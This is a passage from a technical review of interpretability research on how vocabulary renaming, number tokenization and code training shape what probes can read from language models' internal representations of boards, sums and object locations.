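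The proportions of the mixture matter too, and both Othello experiments used equal shares. Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, trained models on English books written in two copies of the same vocabulary with no tokens in common. With equal shares, the model apparently learned English twice, once in each vocabulary. The vectors for matching tokens had an average cosine of 0.02, and the model did slightly worse than one trained on half the data in a single vocabulary (perplexity 26.1 against 25.3). With a 90/10 split, the cosine rose to 0.28, and perplexity on the rarer copy was 32.8, compared with 48.4 for a model trained on that tenth of the data alone.

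More languages can also encourage sharing. Schäfer and colleagues found that when a model was trained on ten equally common copies of English, each copy benefited from the others. When Hua and colleagues trained a model on 20 Othello languages without anchors, the languages formed clusters. Probes transferred well within a cluster but poorly between clusters, and the researchers couldn't control which languages clustered together.

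### Reading activations across vocabularies

The model tracks the board almost equally well in Classic and Iago games, but a board probe fitted on Classic games fails on Iago games. Someone who ran only that test would wrongly conclude that the model had lost track of the board. A failed transfer is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't represent a fact, unless the researcher has also tried a rotation or fitted a new probe.

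Fitting the rotation requires pairs of activations from the same situation in both vocabularies. These pairs are easy to get in Othello, but a researcher who can translate the games could just as easily fit new probes. The rotation is more useful when labels are hard to get, because researchers can fit it on unlabelled pairs and then use it to convert every existing probe to the new vocabulary.

Coordinates also differ between separately trained models, even without renaming. *Measured or Real?* (2026) compared three training runs of the same image classifier. The average correlation between the same feature dimension in two runs was 0.003, and it rose to 0.813 after a rotation fitted on different images.

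Something similar holds for human languages. *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* (2019) used Procrustes alignment to match word representations from models each trained on a single language. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) fitted a rotation on translated sentences, then moved activations from an English model into a German one that was completing a sentence about a country's capital. This usually made the German model more likely to give the English model's answer. Human languages differ in their rules as well as their words, and the match was weaker between languages with less similar grammar.

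Large multilingual models may not always need the rotation. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes for grammatical English, fitted on Llama and Gemma models, partly worked in languages as distant as Japanese and Chinese. Probes fitted on other languages transferred less well. These models use shared tokens and cover many languages, with far more English than any other. All of these conditions encouraged common coordinates in the smaller experiments.

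Even when a model's internal boards match across two languages, training it in one may not help it in the other. Hua and colleagues took models with eight anchors and well-aligned boards and trained them further in one language. Predictions improved in that language but got worse in the other. Both languages improved only when the models had learned from the start to read either language but predict moves in a single shared vocabulary. The shared output vocabulary evidently mattered more for this transfer than matching internal boards.

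### How far the Iago result reaches

The Iago result comes from one small architecture, an equal mixture and a single training run per model. The renaming is also as simple as possible, because every token has exactly one counterpart. A Classic game and its Iago version therefore have the same length, contain the same information and require the same predictions. PGN and FEN differ in all of these respects. If a model doesn't compute some fact because the notation changed, no rotation can recover that fact.

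The split and compositional languages in *mOthello* also change the number of tokens per move. They needed four anchors, while the simplest pair of languages needed two. Some of the transferred probes gave a nearly perfect board with the colours reversed. Hua and colleagues counted these as successes, which is reasonable because a reversed board contains the same information. But an overseer who used such a probe without checking it against a few known positions would get the colour of almost every disc wrong.

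## Splitting numbers into tokens in different ways

Unlike renaming, splitting the same text into larger or smaller tokens changes the number of tokens and how much text the model predicts at each step. Arithmetic is useful for studying this effect because current models split numbers differently. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 have a token for every whole number up to 999, while Gemma 2, Mistral and Qwen 2 use one token per digit.

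### One prediction or three

The sum 347 + 231 = 578 looks like this in the two schemes:

| | Whole-number tokens | Digit tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 347, +, 231, = | 3, 4, 7, +, 2, 3, 1, = |
| Output | 578 | 5, then 7, then 8 |
| Loss | −log p(578) | −log p(5) − log p(7 given 5) − log p(8 given 5 and 7) |
| Loss for a random guess | log 1000 ≈ 6.9 | 3 × log 10 ≈ 6.9 |

A model that guesses has one chance in 1,000 of getting the answer right, whether it chooses once among 1,000 whole-number tokens or three times among ten digit tokens. With whole-number tokens, the model must produce the complete answer at the equals sign, after a single pass through the layers, while with digit tokens it needs to produce only the 5 at that point. It then reads the 5 as input and has another full pass to find the 7.

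Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, argue that this difference matters more than how the model reads the operands. They use the term "output supervision" to mean that the tokens a model must predict determine how much it has to work out in one pass, and so what training teaches it.

They also write that whole-number tokens give no partial credit for correct digits, which is true of the model's top answer but not quite of the loss. Suppose a model has learned only that the answer ends in 8. If it spreads its probability evenly over the hundred tokens that end in 8, its loss is 4.6, the same as for a digit model that has learned the same thing. But whole-number tokens don't show which numbers share a digit, so the model has to learn this from the sums. If it gives 568 and 123 equal probability, the loss pushes both scores down equally,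 although 568 has two digits right.

### Separating the input from the output

An ordinary language model uses the same tokenizer for input and output, so comparing two such models can't show whether the input or output tokenization matters. Baeumel and colleagues separated the two by training small transformers from scratch in four combinations, with numbers either split into digits or kept as single tokens in the input, and likewise in the output. All four shared a vocabulary of 1,003 tokens, and only the tokens after the equals sign counted towards the loss. Each model had four layers and about 3.4 million parameters. They trained 720 models in total, using 10 random seeds for each of 18 training settings per combination.

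In the main experiment, the researchers wrote every number backwards, so that 347 + 231 = 578 became 743 + 132 = 875. Carries go from the units to the hundreds, so a model that writes the units first doesn't need to work out later digits first. The researchers then repeated the experiment with the digits in the usual order. The table gives the best checkpoints' average accuracy on sums that the models had not seen. Each average covers five checkpoints per combination with the units first and four with the hundreds first.

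| Input | Output | Units first | Hundreds first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Whole numbers | Digits | 0.986 | 1.000 |
| Digits | Whole numbers | 0.989 | 0.957 |
| Whole numbers | Whole numbers | 0.853 | 0.899 |

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the differences come from the output tokens and that the input tokens hardly matter. Their training curves support this, since models with the same output tokens learned at a similar pace whatever their input tokens, and models that output digits converged faster and more reliably.

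The units-first accuracies don't support the researchers' view that the output format matters more than the input format. Switching the output from digits to whole numbers lowered accuracy by 1.1 percentage points when the input was digits and by 13.3 when it was whole numbers. Switching the input in the same way lowered accuracy by 1.4 points when the output was digits and by 13.6 when it was whole numbers. By this measure the input matters as much as the output, and most of the drop occurs when both are whole numbers. The hundreds-first results fit the researchers' view better, since accuracy on the test sums was 100% for both combinations with digit output.

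These figures are also noisy. When the input and output both use whole-number tokens, reversing the digits only renames the tokens one for one, so by the symmetry argument it should not affect the results, yet the averages were 0.853 and 0.899. Training settings may matter too. The curves come from runs with a learning rate of 0.0001, but all ten of the best units-first checkpoints with mixed tokens came from runs at ten times that rate.

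The input format probably makes some difference, because a model that reads each number as a single token initially treats 347 and 348 as unrelated symbols, as in the modular sums that Mohamadi and colleagues studied. The experiment made this handicap as small as possible by showing the models practically every sum except the 500 in the test set. There are about 500,000 sums with results up to 999, and each full training run drew 51 million problems.

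Evidence from other tasks also suggests that the input format matters. Junkin and Nathanson blamed failed training on the merged chess tokens in the board description, which their Llama model only had to read. In *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026) trained GPT-2 from scratch on arithmetic with digit tokens. Before each number, they added a token whose vector was computed from the number's value. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 68.7% to 72.4%. But the model also had to produce this token before writing a number, so the experiment also changed what the model was trained to output.

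### What a probe finds at the equals sign

The probe results are better evidence for output supervision than the accuracies are. Baeumel and colleagues fitted linear probes at the equals sign after each layer to read each of the result's three digits, for which chance accuracy is 10%.

- In models that write digits, units first, the probes could read the units digit. The tens and hundreds stayed near chance in every layer, with either kind of input.
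- In models that write whole numbers, all three digits were readable by the last layer, again with either kind of input.

Results were weakest when both input and output were whole numbers. A linear probe only partly recovered the units digit, and a small nonlinear probe did much better. These models also made most of their mistakes in the units digit.

Baeumel and colleagues had predicted the overall pattern from what they call the minimal computation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model computes what it needs to produce the supervised output at each position, and training doesn't directly push it to compute more.

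A high probe score is stronger evidence of addition for the tens and units digits than for the hundreds digit. Finding the hundreds digit takes only an estimate of the total's size, so a linear classifier that sees both operands can do it without any help from the model. In Garg's terms, the floor for that digit is close to 100%, and a high probe score may only mean that the model has brought the operands together at the equals sign. The tens and units digits wrap around after 9, so a linear classifier on the operands' separate digits does little better than chance at finding them. If a linear probe finds them at the equals sign, the model has done some of the addition.

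The word "direct" in the hypothesis also matters, because the loss on the tens digit could still have trained the models, through pre-caching, to prepare that digit at the equals sign. Apparently it didn't, at least in a form that a linear probe can read. Preparing the digit early probably helps little here, since the model can attend to the operands again when the tens digit is due and use all four layers to add them.

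In two middle layers of the models that read whole numbers and write digits, a nonlinear probe predicted the tens and hundreds digits of the sum with above-chance accuracy. Baeumel and colleagues suspect that the probe was doing some of the addition itself. This is plausible because a model that attends to the token 347 may copy information about all three digits to the equals sign, where the probe could use it to add, whereas a model that reads single digits can copy only the 7.

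The practical difference is large for an overseer. Two models can be almost equally good at addition, but before the first output token, a simple probe can read the full answer from one and only a single digit from the other.

### Writing the leading digit first

People write the hundreds digit first, so the first digit of a sum can depend on the later ones. In 347 + 286, the hundreds digits add up to 5, but 47 + 86 = 133 carries a 1, so the answer starts with 6. The loss at the equals sign depends only on the prediction of that first digit, but the model can't reliably get it right without some information about the rest of the sum.

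If models work out whatever the current prediction needs, the later digits should now become more readable. Baeumel and colleagues compared the last-layer probes of the models that write digits. Each cell gives the accuracy with the units first, then with the hundreds first:

| Input | Second digit of the answer | Third digit of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.11 → 0.29 | 0.10 → 0.13 |
| Whole numbers | 0.12 → 0.69 | 0.18 → 0.56 |

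The prediction held, most clearly for the second digit. This agrees with the breadcrumbs explanation of look-ahead. The third digit should matter less because the units digits can change the leading digit only when the tens digits add up to exactly 9, which happens in about one sum in ten.

However, a model needs only the carry from the tens, not the digit they leave behind. If digits were evenly distributed, guessing that digit from the carry alone (9 when there is no carry, 0 when there is one) would be right about 19% of the time. The 0.29 is modestly above that baseline, while the 0.69 is far above it.

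The gap between 0.29 and 0.69 also comes from the input, because both kinds of model write digits and both got every test sum right. Whole-number tokens may make the later digits easier for a probe to read because they deliver all the digits of an operand together. Output supervision sets the minimum that a model must work out at a position, but how much more a probe can find there seems to depend on the input as well.

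*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) proposes that large language models look ahead by just one digit when they write a sum from left to right. Such a model would have trouble with 347 + 253. The tens digits add up to 9, so the answer starts with 6 rather than 5 only because the units, two places away, produce a carry. Baeumel and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that models may be brittle in such cases because the loss never directly rewards them for working out the distant digits.

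### Periodic number features

In a different tokenization experiment, *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked at the vectors for the numbers themselves. It examined when a model's number tokens carry properties that repeat at regular intervals, in a form that a linear probe can read. For example, even numbers recur every two steps, and numbers with the same last digit recur every ten. The last digit of n is written n mod 10, meaning the remainder after dividing n by 10.

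Earlier work often relied on the Fourier transform, which measures how strongly the vectors e(n) for the numbers 0 to N − 1 repeat at a given frequency ν:

F(ν) = (1/√N) Σ e(n) exp(−2πiνn).

A spike at ν = 1/10 means that something repeats every ten numbers. Fu and colleagues prove that a probe can't separate the last digits without power at this frequency or its multiples, but that the power doesn't guarantee success. Their example gives each number a one-dimensional vector,

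e(n) = A × (n mod 10) + B × ⌊n/10⌋,

where ⌊n/10⌋ is n divided by 10 and rounded down. With A = 5, B = 0.03 and a thousand numbers, all the numbers that end in 7 lie close together, and a linear classifier reads the last digit almost perfectly. With B = 31 the spike at 1/10 is exactly as tall, but the last digits are interleaved along the line and the classifier gets at most 10.9% right. The researchers rescale their probe scores much as Garg does, with guessing as the floor, so that chance is 0% and a perfect probe scores 100%.

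In one experiment, researchers trained models on six-digit addition with two tokenizers. One split numbers into three-digit chunks, as Llama 3 does, and the other gave most six-digit numbers their own token. The model trained on three-digit chunks developed linearly readable features for mod 2, mod 5 and mod 10, while the other model developed none of these.

The likely reason is that chunks have to wrap around. In 347,231 + 120,954 = 468,185, the last chunks add up to 1,185, and the model must write 185 and carry one. For every chunk i,

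c_i = (a_i + b_i + carry) mod 1000.

Because 1000 is 2³ × 5³, a remainder modulo 1000 also determines the remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10, and a model can use these smaller problems to solve the larger one. These models also used the same vectors to read and to predict tokens, so the requirements of the output also shaped the vectors of the input numbers. When each number is a single token, no prediction wraps around, and the training text doesn't favour any particular arrangement of the numbers.

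This explanation also concerns output supervision, but the six-digit experiment can't confirm it alone. Its tokenizers changed input and output together, and giving each six-digit number a single token requires a vocabulary of up to a million, so each token appears far less often in training. Fu and colleagues avoided the vocabulary problem in a second comparison, training 300-million-parameter transformers on nine-digit and three-digit addition, both with the tokens 0 to 999. Nine-digit numbers took up to three tokens, and the probes for mod 2, 5 and 10 were almost perfect with both optimizers. Three-digit numbers took one token, and the probes stayed near chance. However, the tasks also differed, because three-digit addition has only about 500,000 different sums and the models saw them all about a thousand times. The two comparisons have different weaknesses, but both results fit the output-supervision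 explanation.

Six-digit addition in base 15 produced readable features for mod 3, 5 and 15, as the explanation predicts. Base 16 produced none, although its sums also wrap around, so wrapping around is not enough by itself. Fu and colleagues point out that 15 splits into 3 × 5 and 10 into 2 × 5, while 16 has no factors that would let a model split the problem into independent parts.

Differences in method may explain why the three-digit result seems to conflict with Baeumel and colleagues' finding that whole-number output makes every digit of the answer readable. Fu and colleagues probed the vectors of the number tokens rather than the computation at the equals sign, and most of their three-digit models never learned to add unseen numbers. Baeumel and colleagues chose their most accurate checkpoints. Even in those checkpoints, the units digit, which is the answer mod 10, was the hardest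 for a linear probe to read when input and output were both whole numbers.

Models trained on ordinary text develop periodic features even though their tokenizers have single tokens for most or all of the numbers up to 999. Fu and colleagues tested eight of them, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, and the mod 10 probe scored at least 99.4% in each. The surrounding text evidently provides the signal they need. A 300-million-parameter model they trained on web text scored 85%. The score fell to 29% when they replaced the numbers in each passage with a run of numbers from other documents, and to chance when they drew every number at random. Giving each number a single token therefore seems to prevent these features only in models trained on little besides sums.

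### Digit-position circuits in pretrained models

Evidence from large pretrained models can only show that tokenization and representation vary together, because models with different tokenizers also differ in training data, size and architecture. Researchers often overlook the tokenizer. In a survey of 120 papers on numerical reasoning from 2024 and 2025, Baeumel and colleagues found that 11 mention how the models split numbers, while 83 compare both kinds of model without mentioning it.

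The most relevant comparison is *Modular Arithmetic*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for digit-position circuits, groups of MLP neurons that each handle one digit of the answer. They scored every neuron by how well its activation distinguished the possible additions at one position, such as 7 + 1 in the units, and grouped the high-scoring neurons.

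They then tested each group by intervention. For example, while the model computed 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced the activations of the units group with those from 261 + 512 = 773. If the group handles the units, the answer should become 573. The table gives the share of additions in which the model's top answer changed exactly as intended.

| Model (all with whole-number tokens) | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
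|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

So these models compute the digits at least partly in parallel, even though each number is a single token. The groups are large, however. In the 8B model, about 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer belonged to one of them. The groups also don't seem to handle carries. When the researchers inserted the units activations from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 carries one, the answer that gained the most probability was 572, which leaves out the carry, rather than 582.

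In Gemma 2 9B, which writes one digit at a time, 70% to 90% of the neurons in each late layer responded at the equals sign to the hundreds digits, which the model needed next. A large group of neurons responding to the tens digits appeared in layers 28 to 31 and then mostly disappeared, and no group responded to the units digits. The minimal computation hypothesis predicts this pattern if the model also checks for a carry from the tens. None of the test sums contained a carry, but the model has to process the tens digits to rule one out.

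The contrast fits the controlled experiment well, but it is based on only one model with digit tokens. Intervening on Gemma's hundreds group also provides little evidence about whether the group is specific to that digit, because the intervention replaces most of the neurons in each layer.

### What models with similar tokens share

In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. The vectors for the numbers 0 to 999 had much the same pattern of similarities in every model, and the 63 strongest Fourier frequencies were identical in all eight. The researchers chose 63 because it was the largest number that gave perfect agreement, which makes the figure less striking. The vectors for other tokens the models shared agreed much less.

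All three families use whole-number tokens, so the study can't show whether tokenization contributes to the similarity. Fu and colleagues found readable periodic features across a wider range of architectures, but they also probed single-token numbers. A model that splits numbers into digits has no vector for 347 in its vocabulary. The nearest equivalent would be its activations at the 7, after attention has brought in information about the 3 and the 4.

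Štefánik and colleagues tested something similar with numbers too long for one token. In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe that assumes a periodic code read the activations at a number's last token and recovered the chunk just before it with 99% accuracy. Accuracy dropped quickly for numbers of more than three tokens and was close to zero for the fifth chunk back. A general-purpose tool for reading activations recovered far less, about 50% at best, so a researcher relying on it might have concluded that the model had dropped most of the number. In the same model, probes fitted on numbers in ordinary prose also worked on numbers in formulas, but the reverse worked poorly.

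A model can treat numbers as strings of digits even when each number is a single token. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with numerical distance, on a roughly logarithmic scale, and with edit distance, the number of characters one must change, insert or delete to turn one string into the other. By edit distance, 100 and 200 are as close as 100 and 101.

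Numerical distance alone explained 61% of the variation in the ratings, edit distance alone explained 21%, and both together explained 73%. The separate figures overlap because numbers close in value often share digits. Writing the numbers as str(347) instead of 347 raised edit distance's share to 31%, and int(347) lowered it to 16%. So a few extra characters in the prompt change how the model compares the same numbers, but both kinds of similarity still affect its ratings.

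Linear probes recovered both numerical distance and edit distance from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, again mixed together. The output of a probe fitted to numerical distance correlated at 0.92 with that distance and at 0.39 with edit distance. Llama has a single token for each of these numbers, so 685 and 785 have no token in common, and the model must have learned from its training text that they share digits.

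Sometimes the mixture leads to mistakes. The researchers told the models they needed a solution of about 785 parts per million and offered test tubes with 685 and 791. The second value is much closer, but the first shares more digits with the target. On such questions, Llama 3.1 8B chose the wrong tube 37% of the time and GPT-4o 0.02%. With five-digit numbers the rates rose to 47% and 0.4%, but these numbers have more digits as well as more tokens, so the increase can't be attributed to tokenization.

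Marjieh and colleagues used numbers below 1,000 to hold tokenization fixed, reasoning that all six models encode each one as a single token. Mixtral is probably an exception, since Baeumel and colleagues list the Mistral family among those with digit tokens. The control should hold for Llama and GPT-4o, so two models that split numbers in the same way can differ greatly in how often shared digits mislead them.

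## Training on code compared with training on prose

Language models train mostly on prose and partly on computer code. Each line of code can change some variables, so a reader has to work through the lines to know their current values, as with a list of moves in a game. Researchers have therefore asked whether training on code teaches models to track changing situations in general, including ones described in prose.

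The table writes the same events in three ways. Bold type marks the text that states what a box contains.

| Event | Prose | Code | Interactive session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | **The key is in Box 0 and the coin is in Box 1.** | **`box0, box1 = ["key"], ["coin"]`** | **`box0, box1 = ["key"], ["coin"]`** |
| The key moves | Move the key from Box 0 to Box 1. | `box1.append(box0.pop())` | `box1.append(box0.pop())`, `print(box1)`, **`['coin', 'key']`** |
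| The coin leaves | Remove the coin from Box 1. | `box1.remove("coin")` | `box1.remove("coin")`, `print(box1)`, **`['key']`** |

After the first row, neither the prose nor the plain code states what a box contains. The code is slightly less explicit, because `box0.pop()` removes the last item without naming it, much as the chess move g1f3 does not name the knight. In the interactive session, Python prints the contents after each step, so a model trained on this text has to predict them and can then read them as input.

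Writing correct code requires keeping track of variables, which could make plain code a stronger training signal than prose. However, *CodeAlchemy* (2026), which describes a method for rewriting code into training data, argues that next-token prediction on code gives only a sparse signal about what programs do. From a line such as `x = foo(y)`, a model learns the syntax but not which values `x` can take.

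### Base models and their code-trained successors

The best-known evidence that code helps comes from Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024). *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* compares pairs of open models in which the second is the first after further training on code. The test describes the contents of seven boxes in English, followed by 1 to 12 operations, and the model has to state what each box now contains. The researchers forced the output into the right format so that formatting errors would not count as tracking errors.

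They grouped the results by how many operations had affected the box, because a model can answer for an untouched box by copying from the first sentence. Their baseline picks up to three objects at random from those mentioned with the box.

| Pair | Effect of code training on boxes that had changed |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 and Code Llama, 13 and 70 billion parameters | Consistently better |
| DeepSeek and DeepSeek-Coder, 7 billion | Consistently better |
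| Llama 2 and Code Llama, 7 billion | Small gain, mostly after a single operation; neither model beats the baseline |
| Gemma and CodeGemma, 8 billion | Small gain after one or two operations; neither model beats the baseline after more than two |

Further training on mathematics brought no consistent gain. A Llama model fine-tuned on arithmetic got 5.9% of the changed boxes right, compared with 4.3% before, and both scores were below the baseline. A Mistral model trained on worked solutions mostly did worse than the original. At 34 billion parameters, Llemma, which is Code Llama trained further on mathematics, scored 47.9%, compared with 45.5% for Code Llama. These results don't show that code is better than an equal amount of mathematics, because the mathematics sets for Llama and Mistral were tiny compared with the 500 billion tokens of code used to train Code Llama, and the larger mathematics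 sets were used on models that had already trained on code.

The gains from code have several possible causes. The code-trained model was trained on more tokens of every kind, and Kim and colleagues did not compare it with a model trained on the same number of extra prose tokens. Code files also differ from prose in content as well as format, and they contain English comments that explain what the code does. Some of the improvement may be unrelated to tracking, since the 13-billion-parameter Code Llama also did better on untouched boxes, where the model only has to copy the initial contents.

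### Training runs with a fixed share of code

Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) removed the first of these problems in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* by training their own models, with 374 million parameters and five random seeds per mixture. In one series, every model saw 132 billion tokens, of which 0 to 90% were code. In the other, every model saw 132 billion tokens of prose plus up to 132 billion tokens of code. They also trained models on prose alone, using the same total numbers of tokens as in the second series.

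Training on code helped when the output was formal. In one task, models translated English sentences into logical expressions, and the sentences contained grammatical structures in positions where the models had not seen them before. Fitted accuracy rose by 14.7 percentage points from no code to all code when the total amount of training data was fixed, and by 16.5 points when code was added to the prose. The models with added code also beat prose-only models trained on equally many tokens, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. The code-trained models did not balance their parentheses more often, which suggests that they had learned more than correct syntax.

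Training on more code made the models worse at turning active English sentences into passive ones. It also lowered their scores on general knowledge and on understanding what a remark implies. Code therefore did not help with every task that requires recombining familiar parts. Petty and colleagues did not test entity tracking, and their models were far smaller than those in which Kim and colleagues found clear gains.

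*The Magic Correlations* (2026) reports similarly mixed effects across nine pretraining mixtures with 25%, 35% or 45% code. In models with one billion parameters, the share of code correlated at −0.94 with accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of how everyday situations continue, and at 0.51 with accuracy on a test of social reasoning. These correlations are weak evidence about code itself, because there were only three levels of code and a larger share of code meant a smaller share of other data. They do count against the idea that code improves the tracking of situations everywhere.

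*On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) used parallel sets of instructions in code and natural language to compare four versions of each of 14 base models: one without fine-tuning, and three fine-tuned on code, natural language, or an equal mixture. Either the code or the mixed version did best on 64% of natural-language tasks. Picking one of the three fine-tuned versions at random would give 67%, because two of them were trained on code. The figure for mathematics and code understanding was 86%, which is more convincing evidence that code helps.

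### Tracking objects in ordinary stories

The boxes task is itself written almost like a program. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) uses short stories instead. In one of them, Sophia puts a key into a basket, moves the key to a box, and then moves a photo from the basket to a bag. The researchers compared the probability a model assigns to a continuation where she takes the key from the box with the probability it assigns to one where she takes it from a wrong place.

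People chose the right continuation 79.3% of the time. The Pythia family of models rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion, and reached the human level at 410 million. Replacing the objects with invented words or absurd ones, such as a volcano in a drawer, changed accuracy by less than three percentage points, so the models were not relying only on common pairings such as keys in boxes.

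These results show that some entity tracking doesn't require a large model specialized in code. It might still require some training on code, since the training data of both main model families included code, as Drożdż and Heilbron acknowledge.

The stories are also much easier than the boxes. Guessing between two continuations gives 50% accuracy, and the model has to track where an object is rather than what a container holds. In the stories the researchers print, the last sentence about the object's movement names its destination, so a model can find the answer by looking up one phrase. To list the contents of a box, it has to combine everything that went in and out. In several printed examples, the wrong continuation even takes the object from a place the story never mentions, so a model could reject it just by preferring words that have already appeared.

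### Printing the state in the training text

The interactive session in the first table is a simple version of an execution trace, a record of what a program does as it runs. Several developers now train models on such traces. *CodeAlchemy* inserts 15 to 25 print statements into each program to show variables, branches and function calls, then runs the program and adds the output to the training data. According to *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026), Code World Model, released in 2025, was the first openly available model trained on Python traces at large scale. Its traces alternate between a line of code and the values of all variables after that line runs.

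In *Debugging code world models*, Rahmani (2026) tested how well this model executes programs. One test repeatedly shuffles the values of five variables with lines such as `a, b, c, d, e = b, a, e, c, d`. The model's accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps, mostly because it miscopied the next command. When Rahmani supplied the correct command at each step, so that the model had to work out only the values, 90% of the final states were right after 128 steps. If errors never cancel out, that corresponds to about one mistake in 1,200 steps.

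A model can execute code reliably when the trace includes the state after every command, but this requires little memory because the model only has to apply one command to the previous state. A chess record that gives a new FEN string after every move works the same way. High accuracy on such text is little evidence of whether the model could keep track of the variables internally.

The model was much worse with strings. It was right on all 70 programs that applied five functions in a row to numbers, lists and other non-string data, but on only 25% of the programs that applied five string functions. It averaged 95.3% on single string functions, so it should have scored about 79% on five if the steps were independent. Rahmani attributes this to the tokenizer. For example, the separator "-." is a single token, but that token doesn't appear when the string "a-.-.b" is tokenized, so the model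 has trouble finding where to split the string. Printing the state apparently helps less when token boundaries change from one step to the next.

*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) made the task harder by printing only part of the state, and only after some of the commands. The printed values turn an otherwise hidden fact into a prediction target, as the randomly annotated piece types do in chess. Between printed values, the model has to infer the arrangement from the commands.

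Researchers first fine-tuned a pretrained transformer with 600 million parameters on sessions of 64 commands. When each command swapped two variables, accuracy dropped quickly as values were printed less often. When each command rearranged all five variables, the transformer never learned the task. They then trained three kinds of network from scratch, each with 280 million parameters, on 15,000 sessions. The transformer failed again. One version of DeltaNet, a recurrent network, learned to track the variables with all five random seeds and kept doing so in sessions longer than any in training.

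The reason for the difference lies in how DeltaNet updates its memory. Leaving aside the part that writes new information, each update multiplies the memory matrix H by

A = I − β k kᵀ,

where k is a vector of length one and the network chooses β. Suppose the memory has one row for each variable, and k points along the difference between rows a and b, so that k = (e_a − e_b)/√2. With β = 2, the update swaps the two rows exactly. With β = 1, both rows become the average of the two values, and the network no longer knows which variable held which. The version of DeltaNet that allows β only up to 1 can therefore blend two values but not exchange them in this way, and it failed the task. The successful version allows β up to 2.

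In ordinary programs, unlike in these sessions, a reader can't always tell what state the variables are in. A line such as `if random() < 0.5: a, b = b, a` doesn't show whether the swap took place, so the reader can only assign probabilities to the possible states. Siems and colleagues show that the natural ways of storing these probabilities in a recurrent network with linear updates can fail, because repeated observations shrink some of the stored numbers towards zero. Success on shuffled variables may therefore not carry over to training on real code.

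### Why transformers succeed in a similar experiment

The transformers' failure is surprising because Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, had already trained transformers to track five objects through up to about 100 shuffles of the same kind. Most of their models had 160 million parameters.

The two experiments differ in what the models had to predict. Li and colleagues trained their models to predict the complete arrangement after every action, but never included it in the input. Siems and colleagues used ordinary next-token prediction, where a printed value is first a target and then part of the input. If the session prints everything, the model can ignore what came before the latest output, and if it prints little, most commands have no direct target. Training with full targets and no such shortcut also worked for the transformers in *Chess-World-Model*,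 which had to output the whole board after each move. One of the two experiments used 900,000 training sequences and the other used 15,000.

An experiment could separate these causes by printing the full state after every command but blocking later tokens from attending to it, so that the printed values serve only as prediction targets. If transformers learned to track the variables from such sessions, the failure would be due to how ordinary traces reveal the state, and not to the architecture alone.

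### Inside a model that tracks boxes

All the evidence so far concerns outputs. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines how models arrive at their answers in the boxes task. Most of its results are for the 13-billion-parameter Code Llama, one of the models that had clearly gained from code training.

The researchers gave the model a description and a series of operations, ending with a query such as "Box 1 contains the", and fitted linear probes at the last word. One set of probes predicted which of the seven boxes each object was in. For objects mentioned in the text, these probes were right less than 30% of the time, with chance at about 12%. Another set predicted only whether an object was in the box named in the query, and was right nearly 90% of the time, with chance at 50%. The researchers also probed the words of each operation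 for the updated contents of the boxes it affected, but could not decode those contents.

So the model keeps no running record of all the boxes, at least in a form these probes can detect. When the query names a box, the model gathers the relevant objects from the earlier text all at once. This fits the idea that models compute what the next tokens require. A model trained on Othello needs the whole board at every move because a move can depend on any part of it, but few words in ordinary text depend on the contents of every container mentioned so far.

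The method has a flaw that the standard test doesn't reveal. When the text describes removing an object from a box, the model marks the object as removed but doesn't link that mark to the box. This works on the standard test because it never has two objects of the same kind. Tang and colleagues designed three tests in which the method should fail, and measured how often the models wrongly left the object out.

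| Test | Code Llama, 13 billion | Llama 3.1, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the text removes it from Box 0 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes the peach from one box and then puts it into another | 62% | 1% |

The second test is cleaner than the first, whose instruction is impossible to follow, so a reader might also suspect a mistake in the text. In the cases where Code Llama had failed, erasing the mark from its activations brought back the missing object 66% of the time in the first test, 73% in the second and 24% in the third. The mark is therefore a cause of the errors, although in the third test the model also has to get the order of the operations right.

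Code training can thus raise scores on entity tracking without giving a model a complete internal record of the situation. Tang and colleagues did not probe the version of Llama 2 that Code Llama was made from, so it is unknown whether code training changed the mechanism.

### Probing for the state of a program

A model might track state more when it reads or writes programs. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) trained a 350-million-parameter transformer on programs for Karel, a simulated robot that turns, moves and handles markers on an eight-by-eight grid. Each training text shows five pairs of grids, with the world before and after the program runs, followed by the program. The texts never show the grids during the run. The trained model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new tasks.

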